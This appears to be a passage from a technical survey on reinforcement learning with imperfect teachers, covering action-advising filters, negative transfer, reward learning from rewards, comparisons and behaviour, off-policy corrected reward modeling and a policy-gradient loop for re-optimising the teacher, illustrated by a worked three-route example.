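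The rule can also block good advice when the reward changes but the best policy does not. If the target reward were the training reward minus 10 points per trip, A would still be the best route, but the teacher's value would drop by 10 and the test would fail. Rescaling the rewards or adding potential-based shaping can cause the same problem. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that IAA assumes rewards of similar scale and structure. In Atari, they partly meet this assumption by replacing every reward with its sign.

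The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the target reward were the training reward plus a bonus of 10 for route B. The three returns would be −3, 5 and −8, and the teacher's value would be

$$0.90(-3) + 0.095(5) + 0.005(-8) = -2.265$$

This differs from −3.215 by only 0.95, so the advice passes, even though A is now 8 points worse than B. The teacher seldom takes B, so the bonus barely changes its own average return. No $\epsilon$ handles both cases correctly, because the harmless change produces a difference of 10 and the harmful one only 0.95.

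In longer tasks, a single fault can block a lot of good advice. A new 7-point penalty at one step lowers the value of every state that leads to it. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a threshold of $\epsilon = 1$, the difference in value exceeds the threshold for the 18 steps before the penalty, even if only the last of the teacher's directions is wrong.

### Comparing actions under the target reward

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, avoid comparing values across two rewards. Their method, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), first runs the teacher in the student's environment and learns the teacher's action values from the rewards there. If the student has a different reward from the teacher, these values therefore reflect the target reward. The teacher then takes over only when its own policy is better than the student's by more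 than $\epsilon$:

$$V_{\pi^T}(s) - \sum_a \pi^S(a \mid s)\,Q_{\pi^T}(s,a) > \epsilon$$

In the three-route example, a student that always takes B does better than the teacher, so the teacher doesn't intervene. A student that always takes C gets −12, so with $\epsilon = 1$ the teacher intervenes and usually takes A. This raises the return by about 2.5 points but still misses the best route. Adding a constant to every return changes both sides of the comparison equally, so it no longer affects whether the teacher intervenes.

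TS2C also limits how much worse than the teacher the agents can do together. The difference in return between the mixed policy $\mu$ and the teacher is the expected discounted sum of the advantages, $Q_{\pi^T}(s,a) - V_{\pi^T}(s)$, over the steps that $\mu$ takes. The advantage averages zero when the teacher acts and at least $-\epsilon$ when the rule lets the student act. Therefore

$$J_{\text{target}}(\mu) \ge J_{\text{target}}(\pi^T) - \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

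Under this rule, the student's return has a lower limit but no upper limit, so the student can outperform its teacher. Xue and colleagues show that a rule based on how far the student's actions differ from the teacher's also imposes an upper limit. In their example, a cautious teacher follows a slow vehicle and overrules the student whenever the student tries to overtake. The lower limit is less useful under a reward mismatch because it depends on the teacher's return under the target reward, which may already be poor.

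Xue and colleagues tested TS2C in a driving simulator with strong, medium and weak teachers. The student reached similar performance within 200,000 steps with all three. With the medium and weak teachers, importance advising and a method based on action differences left the student close to its teacher's level. The three teachers were checkpoints from different stages of one training process, so the weaker ones had the same goal but less training.

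An additional rule in TS2C hands control to the teacher when several networks disagree in their estimates of action values, which usually means the state is unfamiliar. The rule is sensible when the teacher is merely imperfect, but it would cause problems after a change of reward, because a teacher with the wrong reward may perform worst in unfamiliar states.

The action values are also accurate only if the student follows the teacher's policy afterwards, a problem that Fachantidis and colleagues identified. If the student starts a good plan that the teacher would not complete, the first step gets a low value and the teacher may interrupt the plan.

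### Letting the student set the weight of the advice

A student can also learn from its teacher and its rewards at the same time. *TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) adds $w\ln \pi^T(a \mid s)$ to the reward at each step, which penalises the student for actions to which the teacher gives a low probability. The weight $w$ controls the size of the penalty.

For the three routes, $-\ln \pi^T$ is 0.105 for A and 2.354 for B. A student trained on the combined score prefers B when

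$$-5 - 2.354w > -10 - 0.105w$$

which holds for any $w$ below about 2.22. With a larger weight, the student copies the teacher and takes A.

TGRL (Teacher Guided Reinforcement Learning) sets the weight by training a second policy, $\pi_R$, on the target reward alone. It writes the weight as $w = \alpha/(1+\nu)$, where $\alpha$ is the largest weight allowed, and adjusts $\nu$ after each round of training:

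$$\nu \leftarrow \nu - \eta\bigl[J_{\text{target}}(\pi) - J_{\text{target}}(\pi_R)\bigr], \qquad \nu \ge 0$$

If the student $\pi$ does worse than the unaided policy, $\nu$ rises and the teacher's weight falls. Suppose $\alpha = 4$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\nu$ starts at 0. The student settles on A, which scores −10, while the unaided policy finds B, which scores −5, so each round adds 0.5 to $\nu$. After two rounds the weight is 2 and the student switches to B.

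The example also shows a drawback of the method, because the student drops the teacher's advice only after the unaided policy has solved the problem. In the experiments, half of the training trips came from the unaided policy. Both policies learn from the same pool of experience, which helps the unaided one with tasks it could not solve alone.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested teachers with success rates of 80% and 40%. In a small maze, students reached 100% with either teacher. In Lava Crossing, where ordinary reinforcement learning never succeeded, students reached 97% with the better teacher and 65% with the worse one. A poor teacher is therefore better than none in that task, but if the unaided policy learns nothing useful, comparing against it cannot show whether the advice was bad. TGRL also uses one weight for all states, so the weight has to be a compromise when a teacher is right in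 most states and badly wrong in a few.

### When a teacher does more harm than good

Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016), in *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, give a formal account of negative transfer. They measure regret over a whole period of learning, as the total reward an agent misses compared with the best policy. Let $\rho$ be the teacher's regret divided by that of a student learning alone. If the teacher controls a constant share $\beta$ of the steps, the limit on the student's regret is multiplied by

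$$1 - \beta + \rho\beta$$

A perfect teacher has $\rho = 0$, so a share of 20% reduces the limit by 20%. If $\rho = 3$, the same share raises the limit by 40%. Negative transfer occurs when $\rho > 1$.

The ratio $\rho$ depends on how long learning lasts. Suppose a student without help tries each of the three routes ten times and then always takes B. It misses 50 points on A and 70 on C, 120 in total, and nothing afterwards. The teacher misses 4.535 points on every trip, so $\rho$ is 1.13 after 30 trips and 3.78 after 100. Even a teacher that misses only 1 point per trip becomes worse than no teacher after 120 trips. Zhan and colleagues likewise note that high-quality knowledge can cause negative transfer if the student would eventually outperform it.

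Zhan and colleagues also derive a test for negative transfer from the teacher's returns in both tasks. Negative transfer occurs when the drop in the teacher's return from its own task to the target task exceeds the difference between the teacher's return in its own task and the student's return in the target task. For the three routes, the drop is 6.32 and the difference for a random beginner is $-3.215 - (-9) = 5.785$, so the test predicts harm. The teacher's return in its own task cancels, so the condition is met whenever the student earns more than the teacher under the target reward. Designers can check this only by running the teacher in the target task, which Zhan and colleagues warn usually takes substantial resources.

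One method starts the teacher's share of control at one half and halves it in each of ten rounds. In a combination-lock task, a grid world and a block puzzle, students reached optimal behaviour even when their teachers gave random advice or always recommended the worst action. Students with these bad teachers learned more slowly than a student with no teacher, so phasing out the advice made the harm temporary but did not prevent it.

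Recent experiments with language models also favour withdrawing the teacher before training ends. In *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026), students stayed near the teacher's level under permanent supervision, but exceeded it in all three environments when the teacher withdrew once they were competent enough. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) compared several guidance schedules. Constant guidance stopped helping early, and the best final reward came from removing guidance at step 200 rather than reducing it gradually until the last step.

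Discarding all doubtful supervision also discards some that is useful. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) examined guidance on problems that the teacher had failed to solve. Removing this guidance worked slightly better than keeping it at full weight, but reducing its weight worked better still. Weighting each attempt according to how much the student could learn from it raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 57.1%. These teachers had the same task as the student and made mistakes on it, so the result may not extend to a teacher that consistently pursues a different reward.

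### Choosing a response

The designers can filter the advice, let it decay, fine-tune the teacher's weights and use them as the new agent, or re-optimise the teacher so that it gives better advice.

| Response | When it suits the task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the advice | The teacher is right in some states and wrong in others | The student is alone wherever the filter blocks advice |
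| Let the advice decay | The teacher beats a beginner under the target reward | Early advice can waste experience |
| Fine-tune the teacher as the new agent | The new agent can have the same network and inputs | Old behaviour can persist |
| Re-optimise the teacher | The teacher has useful skills but recommends the wrong actions | A faulty reward model produces faulty advice |

Decaying advice is the obvious first choice because it is simple and had the highest median in the Atari tests. Before using it, the designers should compare the teacher with a beginner under the target reward, which takes a modest number of trips for the three routes. If the teacher is worse overall but sound in some states, a filter can limit the harm from its bad advice.

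Fine-tuning has the advantage of producing the final agent directly, but in the Gridworld it did worse than training from scratch. With a reward only at the goal, fine-tuning all the teacher's weights gave a final return of 0.06, against 0.53 for a new agent. With the more informative reward, the returns were 0.35 and 0.63. Fine-tuning raised the score by 73% in the Atari game Carnival, so it can work when the tasks are similar enough. Re-optimisation also starts from the teacher's existing weights, so it may have the same problem.

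Re-optimisation makes most sense when the missing action is hard to find. A student choosing between three routes will soon try B on its own. If the student instead had to find a sequence of 50 correct moves, it might never do so without advice, and filtering the teacher's advice would only leave it to keep searching. A teacher whose policy already includes most of those moves may need only a small change to recommend the whole sequence.

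### Why keep a student at all?

If re-optimisation produces a teacher that does well on the target task, the designers could use that teacher instead of training a student. When both agents have the same inputs and run on the same hardware, and the improved teacher performs well enough, training a student adds nothing.

Often the teacher cannot take the student's place, however good it is, because the robot lacks the teacher's sensors. In one of Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen to a target position. The teacher could observe the pen's position and velocity and succeeded 78% of the time, but the student had only touch sensors and a sense of its own joints. The student succeeded 54% of the time by pure imitation, because the teacher never needed to feel for the pen and so never showed how. It reached 73% with TGRL and 47% when it learned without a teacher.

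Size can be another reason to use a student instead of its teacher. In *Residual Advantage*, Chen and Pang (2026) trained language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, guided by an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Their best 4-billion-parameter student averaged 38.6% on three benchmarks, compared with 44.0% for the original teacher, but it is half the size and cheaper to run. Training the teacher further on the student's attempts raised the students' accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points compared with keeping the teacher fixed. The teacher and students had the same measure of success throughout, so adapting a teacher to its student can help even without a reward mismatch.

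Performing well is also different from advising well. Fachantidis and colleagues argue that a teacher should ideally recommend actions that are good on average, whatever the student does next, and the best policy for the target task may not do that. Conversely, a teacher can be useful without being good enough to deploy. The Lava Crossing students reached 65% success with a teacher that succeeded only 40% of the time.

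## Learning the target reward from the student's experience

A teacher can learn about the target reward from the rewards the student receives, from comparisons between the student's trips, or from the student's actions alone. Numerical rewards need the fewest assumptions, so the designers should use them if they can. Comparisons help when a person can say which of two trips was better but cannot score either one. Actions alone are a last resort for when the teacher can watch the student but has no access to its rewards. Guo and colleagues require the teacher to learn to adapt when the reward changes, and the kind of data available limits how well it can.

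### Fitting a model to numerical rewards

Suppose the student's record holds $N$ steps, and step $i$ gave reward $r_i$ for action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. The designers choose a reward model $\hat R_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as a linear function or a neural network, and minimise the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(r_i - \hat R_\theta(s_i,a_i)\bigr)^2$$

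For any state and action, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average observed reward, so random noise cancels out over many visits. The student doesn't have to be competent, because a novice that crosses the mud by mistake receives the same penalty as an expert that crosses it on purpose. Steps taken on the teacher's advice are as useful as those the student chooses itself.

If the record holds only each trip's total reward, the designers can fit the sum of the model's predictions to that total. They then cannot tell how the reward divides among the steps, for example whether the penalty for mud applies on entering the mud or on leaving it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that the totals determine the reward function except for potential-based shaping, which does not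 change the best policy, and the rewards of transitions that no trip can reach.

Their paper shows which rewards remain possible under each kind of data, even with unlimited data. When more than one remains, the reward is only partially identifiable.

| What the teacher observes | What remains unknown with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| The reward at every step | Nothing, for the states and actions in the data |
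| The total reward of each trip | Shaping that leaves every total unchanged |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trips | Shaping, and a constant added to every trip |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trips | Also the size of the gaps between trips |
| Actions of a noisily optimal student | Shaping, and how reward divides among possible next states |
| Actions of an optimal student | Everything except which actions are best |

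The teacher can tolerate most of this ambiguity if it only needs an optimal policy for the same environment, but not if the dynamics change. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward inferred from behaviour can then be almost arbitrary wherever the transitions differ, if rewards can depend on the next state.

### Fitting a model to comparisons

The usual model for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability of preferring trip $\tau_1$ to trip $\tau_2$ depend on the difference between their returns:

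$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\bigl(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Given $M$ comparisons, each with a preferred trip $\tau_w$ and a rejected trip $\tau_l$, the designers minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ln\sigma\bigl(\hat G_\theta(\tau_w^j) - \hat G_\theta(\tau_l^j)\bigr)$$

where $\hat G_\theta$ is the model's predicted return. Under the target reward, a person who fits this model prefers route B to route A 99.3% of the time and route A to route C 88.1% of the time. The designers can recover the 2-point gap between A and C from the second figure, since $\ln(0.881/0.119) \approx 2$.

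Noisy comparisons are therefore more informative than perfect ones, which give only the order of the trips. The order is not enough to choose the better action if actions have random outcomes. Suppose a new action leads to B or C with equal probability, so its average return is −8.5, which is better than A's −10. If C's return were −30, the order of the three routes would be the same, but the new action would average −17.5 and A would be better.

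With a gap of 5 points, a person reverses the preference between A and B only about once in 150 comparisons, so a small sample may contain no reversals. In that case, the loss keeps falling as the predicted gap grows, and the designers have to penalise large weights or stop training early.

Comparisons also constrain the weights less than numerical rewards do. Suppose the model is linear in steps, mud and bridge, and the designers know the exact gap of 5 points between B and A. Route B has two more steps and no mud, so the step weight $w_1$ and the mud weight $w_2$ must satisfy

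$$2w_1 - w_2 = 5$$

Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$, so the model rewards every extra step. It still ranks B first among the three routes, but it would rank a pointless nine-step detour above B. A few trips with numerical rewards would correct the step weight.

*PrefO2O* (2026) adapts a preference model from one task to another by giving each comparison a weight in the Bradley–Terry loss. The weight is high only when the match between the tasks is unambiguous and the new behaviour resembles behaviour from the old task. The method computes a reward for each step by scoring a sliding window of the most recent states and actions. The weights reduce the influence of unreliable labels, but also of unfamiliar behaviour, where the rewards may differ most.

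### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain an agent's actions. It needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's reward determines its actions. The simplest is that the agent acts optimally. Under this assumption, if a student always takes B, we can infer that B is at least as good as A and C, but not how much better it is.

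A common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that the agent takes better actions more often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

Here $Q^*$ is the optimal value function, and a larger $\beta$ makes the agent more consistent. At $\beta = 0.5$, a student that knows the target returns takes A about 7.4% of the time, B about 89.9% and C about 2.7%. The designers can recover the difference in return between two actions by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities and dividing by $\beta$. For B and A, this gives $\ln(0.899/0.074)/0.5 \approx 5$.

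If the designers wrongly assume that $\beta = 1$, every difference comes out half as large, but the routes keep the same order. But even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics can produce a very different reward, as *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves.

The discount factor matters because of potential-based shaping. Shaping the reward with a potential $\Phi$ leaves behaviour unchanged at the student's true discount factor $\gamma_1$, so an IRL method cannot tell whether the reward it learns includes this shaping. If the teacher uses a different factor $\gamma_2$, the shaping no longer cancels and leaves an extra reward of $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\Phi(s')$ at every step. For example, if $\gamma_1$ is 0.99, $\gamma_2$ is 0.98 and the potential is 1,000, the extra reward is 10 per step.

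These are worst-case results, and a method that rules out implausibly large rewards could avoid some of them. Designers who built the student also know its discount factor, but they are less likely to know exactly how its actions depend on its reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that reward inference is not robust to any error of this kind if it assumes the student is optimal, but is robust to several if it assumes Boltzmann rationality. Skalse and Abate later showed that, under Boltzmann rationality, small errors in the observed action probabilities can still lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

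The behavioural model must also specify which options the student knows about. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues in which a wrong assumption about these options has catastrophic effects. For example, a student that has not discovered route B might choose A over C. A teacher that assumes the student knows all three routes will then conclude that A is better than B.

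Missing observations can have a similar effect. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) points out that a good decision can look poor if the record omits something the decision-maker could see. A teacher without touch sensors could make this mistake when interpreting the actions of a robot hand that has them.

### When the demonstrator is still learning

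Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator is competent, but an action-advising student is usually a novice. If the student chooses among the three routes at random, a Boltzmann model assigns them equal value. A related limit applies when an expert is slightly wrong about the objective. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the learned reward then carries over to new environments only about as well as the expert's own behaviour does.

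The teacher's advice makes the problem worse. If the student follows all of it, the student chooses actions with the teacher's probabilities. A Boltzmann fit with $\beta = 1$ then puts A $\ln(0.90/0.095) \approx 2.25$ points above B and 5.19 above C. The gaps under the training reward are 2 and 5, so the teacher has nearly recovered its old reward. IRL should therefore leave out advised steps, although reward regression can keep them.

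Some methods infer the student's reward from how it learns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) assumes that each policy update follows the gradient of the student's return, so the sequence of policies indicates which reward the student is trying to increase. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses the student's states and actions instead of its policies, but assumes that the learning rate is small and that the observer knows it. These assumptions are more realistic for an artificial student than for a person, although designers who can look up the student's learning rate can probably record its rewards too.

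In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can learn with weaker assumptions. They first consider a no-regret learner, whose average loss per step eventually falls to zero. An observer that copies the learner's last action in each state can do nearly as well as the learner. But the observer cannot reliably recover the rewards of the other actions, because a learner that always takes one action might consider the rest equally good or much worse.

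The observer can recover more if the learner gradually approaches Boltzmann rationality. The error bound applies only after the learner has tried every action, and it is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest one. At $\beta = 1$, a student that knows the target returns takes route C about 0.09% of the time, so the bound includes a factor of about 1,100. As the student improves, it takes the bad routes less often, so the observer can learn less from its behaviour about how bad they are.

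### A route the student has not tried

Coverage is the extent to which the data include the relevant states and actions. Early in training, a student visits few of the states that a better policy would reach. Suppose a task requires a sequence of correct moves and any mistake sends the student back to the start. A student that gets each move right half the time reaches the eleventh move on about one attempt in 1,000, so its data contain almost no rewards from later stages.

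Advice can also narrow the range of actions the student tries. The teacher in the three-route example takes C with probability 0.005, so a student that always follows its advice has a 61% chance of never taking C in 100 trips. A student choosing at random has less than a 2% chance of missing C in ten trips.

Suppose the student has tried A and B but not C, and the designers fit a linear model to the total rewards. With weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ for steps, mud and bridge, the data give

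$$3w_1 + w_2 = -10, \qquad 5w_1 = -5$$

so $w_1 = -1$ and $w_2 = -7$, which are correct. The bridge weight $w_3$ appears in neither equation. A minimum-norm fit chooses the solution with the smallest sum of squares, so it sets $w_3$ to 0. Gradient descent from zero gives the same answer, because each update is a combination of the feature vectors in the data and none of them includes a bridge.

If gradient descent starts from the training reward's weights, $(-1, 0, -4)$, it corrects the mud weight but leaves the bridge weight at −4.

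| Route | True target return | Prediction, starting from zero | Prediction, starting from the training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| B | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| C | −12 | −4 | −8 |

Both models fit the data perfectly, but the first ranks route C first. A greedy teacher that used it would lose 7 points per trip, compared with 5 before the repair. The second model underestimates the bridge penalty by half but still ranks route B first.

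### When to start from the training reward

Starting from the training reward helps if it roughly matches the target reward for whatever the student has not tried. In the example, the bridge is bad under both. But if the student had tried only B and C, the mud weight would have stayed at its training value of 0. The model would then predict −3 for A and recommend it, which is the mistake the designers wanted to fix.

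The model can also keep predicting a penalty that no longer applies. Suppose someone repairs the bridge, so that the target reward no longer penalises crossing it. Route C would then return −4 and be the best choice, but the model would still predict −8. The teacher would recommend B, the student would rarely cross the bridge, and the error could last indefinitely, with 1 point lost per trip. If the model instead overestimated the reward for C, the teacher would send the student there, and a single trip could correct the error. That correction requires new trips, so it can't happen if the designers re-optimise the teacher on a fixed record.

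*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that gradient descent from a trained model tends to find solutions close to it, and adds an explicit penalty to strengthen this effect. For the routes, the corresponding loss is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \bigl(G_i - w^\top x_i\bigr)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_{\text{train}}\rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ holds the features of trip $i$, $G_i$ is its return and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With one trip on A, one on B and $\lambda = 2$, the model predicts −6.2 for A and −7.1 for B. It therefore keeps the old ranking even though the data contradict it. With ten trips on each route, the predictions are −8.9 and −5.7, and B is ahead. A strong pull towards the training reward can therefore preserve an old error even where coverage is good.

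Previous experience can greatly reduce the new data required. In *Basis for Intentions* (2022), Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine first trained an agent on many tasks to learn successor features, then inferred the reward for a new goal from fewer than 100 demonstrated trajectories. A teacher trained on only one reward has less experience to draw on. According to *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), it is poorly understood when a trained starting point saves data, even for simple networks.

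The simplest remedy is to have the student cross the bridge once. That trip earns 7 points less than taking B, but it sets the bridge weight to −8 whichever starting point is used. If the crossing is too dangerous, the designers have to allow for the uncertainty in another way, such as using an ensemble of models or a pessimistic prediction.

### Correcting for data from another policy

Even if the student has tried every route, it may have taken them in different proportions from the new policy. A flexible enough model can fit all the routes, but a simpler one may fit the common routes better than the rare ones. Suppose the model has the correct penalty per step but uses a single penalty for mud and the bridge, whose true penalties are 7 and 8. If nine in ten of the student's trips through mud or over the bridge went through mud, the best fit is 7.1. If the new policy crosses the bridge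 on nine in ten of these trips, the best fit for that policy is 7.9.

Importance weighting, which IAA applies to its value updates, can also correct these proportions without new data. Here it multiplies each trip's loss by the ratio of the trip's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. In this example, the mud trips get a weight of 1/9 and the bridge trips a weight of 9, which raises the fitted penalty from 7.1 to 7.9.

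Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea to language models. Their reward model learns from comparisons of responses written by an initial model $\pi^1$, but training then produces a different policy $\pi^i$. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, unlimited data from $\pi^1$ will not give the best fit for $\pi^i$. They therefore weight each comparison between a preferred response $a_w$ and a rejected response $a_l$ to prompt $s$ by

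$$\frac{\pi^i(a_w \mid s)\,\pi^i(a_l \mid s)}{\pi^1(a_w \mid s)\,\pi^1(a_l \mid s)}$$

Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), needs no new labels. It trains the policy for 100,000 samples, refits the reward model to the original comparisons with these weights, and then continues training the policy.

The correction requires the old policy to give a positive probability to every action the new policy might take. A softmax policy always meets this condition, but a finite record may still leave out unlikely actions. If the record has no trips on route C, the designers cannot learn anything about that route by reweighting. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which fits one reward model for several candidate advertising policies, likewise limits its target to cases that the logging policy could produce.

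Rare actions also make the weighted estimate unreliable. Suppose 1,000 trips follow the teacher's probabilities and the new policy splits its trips equally between B and C. The five or so trips on C each have a weight of 100. A standard measure of effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares, and by this measure the record is equivalent to only about 19 trips. In longer tasks, the designers have to multiply the ratios for all the steps, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 50 steps gives a weight of 117.

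Ackermann and colleagues limit this problem by shrinking the weights towards 1. Among other adjustments, they raise the ratio to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of 100 into about 1.005. Ratios for whole responses can be much larger, but even $e^{100}$ becomes about 1.11, so the correction is very mild.

The results are still encouraging. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the average win rate over three runs rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6% with two rounds of correction. A larger reward model both labelled the training data and made the final judgements. In a separate single-run comparison, the win rate rose from 59.6% to 71.7%. But most of that gain may come from another part of the method, which penalises movement away from the latest policy rather than the original one. That change alone raised the win rate to 67.5%.

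*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a larger gain, from 21.0% to 57.6%, when it adds OCRM to a different training method, but the OCRM result comes from one run. The paper also describes OCRM as retraining on the current policy's responses, whereas the original method reweights old responses, so the two tests may not have used the same procedure.

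In action advising, the old policy is the mixture of teacher and student that generated the data, and it changes as the student learns. Designers therefore need to record the probability of each action when the student takes it, because they may not be able to reconstruct that probability later.

### Checking and updating the model

Designers usually check the model by setting aside some data and measuring the model's error on it. They should set aside whole trips, because steps from the same trip tend to be similar. The check still covers only the kinds of trip in the record. If every trip uses A or B, a model that predicts −4 for C passes with zero error. Reporting the number of trips on each route next to the error would show which routes the check doesn't cover.

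Weighting the errors by the new policy's probabilities makes the check more relevant, but setting data aside for it leaves less for training. *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* (2026) uses the same data for training and checking, and corrects for the reuse. In its experiments, the corrected measure gave better stopping points for training than cross-validation or separate held-out samples. The theory assumes normally distributed features, but the paper also reports promising experiments without that assumption.

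As the policy changes, the designers also have to decide when to refit the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) makes a small update after every round of policy training. Ackermann and colleagues got better results refitting every 100,000 samples than every 25,000 or 50,000. They suggest that more frequent refitting did worse because their method resets the policy's value estimates at each refit, so the result does not show that frequent updates are harmful in general.

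Fresh data are better than reweighted data when the designers can collect them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a process that collects new comparisons from the latest policy in each round. The reward model can learn from the new comparisons alone, from all the data so far, or from a fixed-size sample drawn from every round. For a teacher, keeping the old data clearly helps as long as the target reward stays the same. Once the student settles on B, its new trips no longer show how bad A is, and a model fitted only to those trips could make A look attractive again.

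## Re-optimising the teacher with a limited number of policy-gradient steps

Fitting a reward model does not change the teacher's advice, because the teacher still follows its old policy. Re-optimisation changes that policy in small steps, each along the policy gradient, which is the direction that raises the model's predicted return fastest. The designers can estimate this gradient from sampled trajectories without a formula for the environment's dynamics.

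### Deriving the policy gradient

Let $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$ be a trajectory and $\hat G(\tau)$ its discounted return under the reward model $\hat R$. The teacher's predicted return is the average over all trajectories:

$$\hat J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,\hat G(\tau), \qquad p_\theta(\tau) = P(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Only $p_\theta(\tau)$ depends on the policy's parameters $\theta$. For any positive function, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \ln p$, so

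$$\nabla \hat J = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,\hat G(\tau)\,\nabla \ln p_\theta(\tau)$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the transitions do not contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero and only the policy's terms remain:

$$\nabla \hat J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\hat G(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr]$$

The designers can therefore run the teacher, score each trajectory with the reward model and average the results. This estimate is correct on average but noisy. To reduce the noise, they can use the identity

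$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla \ln\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

It follows that multiplying $\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ by anything already fixed before the agent chooses $a_t$ adds nothing on average. The designers can drop the rewards from before time $t$ and subtract an estimate $\hat V(s_t)$ of the state's value. The result is

$$\nabla \hat J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat A_t\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr], \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k \hat R(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

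$\hat A_t$ estimates the advantage of the action. The update makes an action more likely if it turns out better than expected and less likely if it turns out worse. Practical versions usually omit the factor $\gamma^t$, as does the formula in *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor would give step 500 less than 1% of the weight of the first step.

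For a softmax policy and a single decision, the gradient has a simple form. The derivative of $\ln\pi(a)$ with respect to the logit $\theta(b)$ is $1-\pi(b)$ if $a = b$ and $-\pi(b)$ otherwise. Averaging over actions gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat J}{\partial \theta(b)} = \pi(b)\bigl[\hat R(b) - \hat J\bigr]$$

A policy-gradient step raises an action's logit if the action's expected return is above the policy's average, but the increase is proportional to the probability that the policy already gives the action. The teacher is therefore slow to learn a good action that it almost never takes.

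### The full loop

The designers store the teacher's original policy $\pi_0$ and start the loop from it. They choose the number of gradient steps $K$, the step size $\eta$ and a penalty weight $\beta \ge 0$.

1. Let the teacher advise the student for a fixed period. At every step, record the state, action, reward, next state and the probability of the action under the mixed policy $\mu$.
2. Add the new transitions to the old ones and update the reward model $\hat R$.
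3. Sample a batch of trajectories from the current teacher policy $\pi_\theta$.
4. Score each step as $\hat r_t = \hat R(s_t,a_t) - \beta \ln\bigl[\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)\bigr]$.
5. Add up the discounted scores from each step onwards, update $\hat V$ and subtract it to get the advantages $\hat A_t$.
6. Set $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\hat g$, where $\hat g$ is the batch's estimate of the policy gradient.
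7. Repeat items 3 to 6 until the policy has taken $K$ gradient steps.
8. Test the new policy on real target rewards. If it passes, resume advising with it. Otherwise, restore the previous policy. Return to item 1.

Guo and colleagues describe a method in which the teacher observes the student, collects data from it and adapts its reward function.

The student keeps learning by its own rule while the teacher re-optimises its policy. If the teacher changes its advice after every few trips, the student may receive contradictory suggestions for the same state. A longer period between teacher updates avoids this and gives the reward model more data, but the student follows the old advice for longer.

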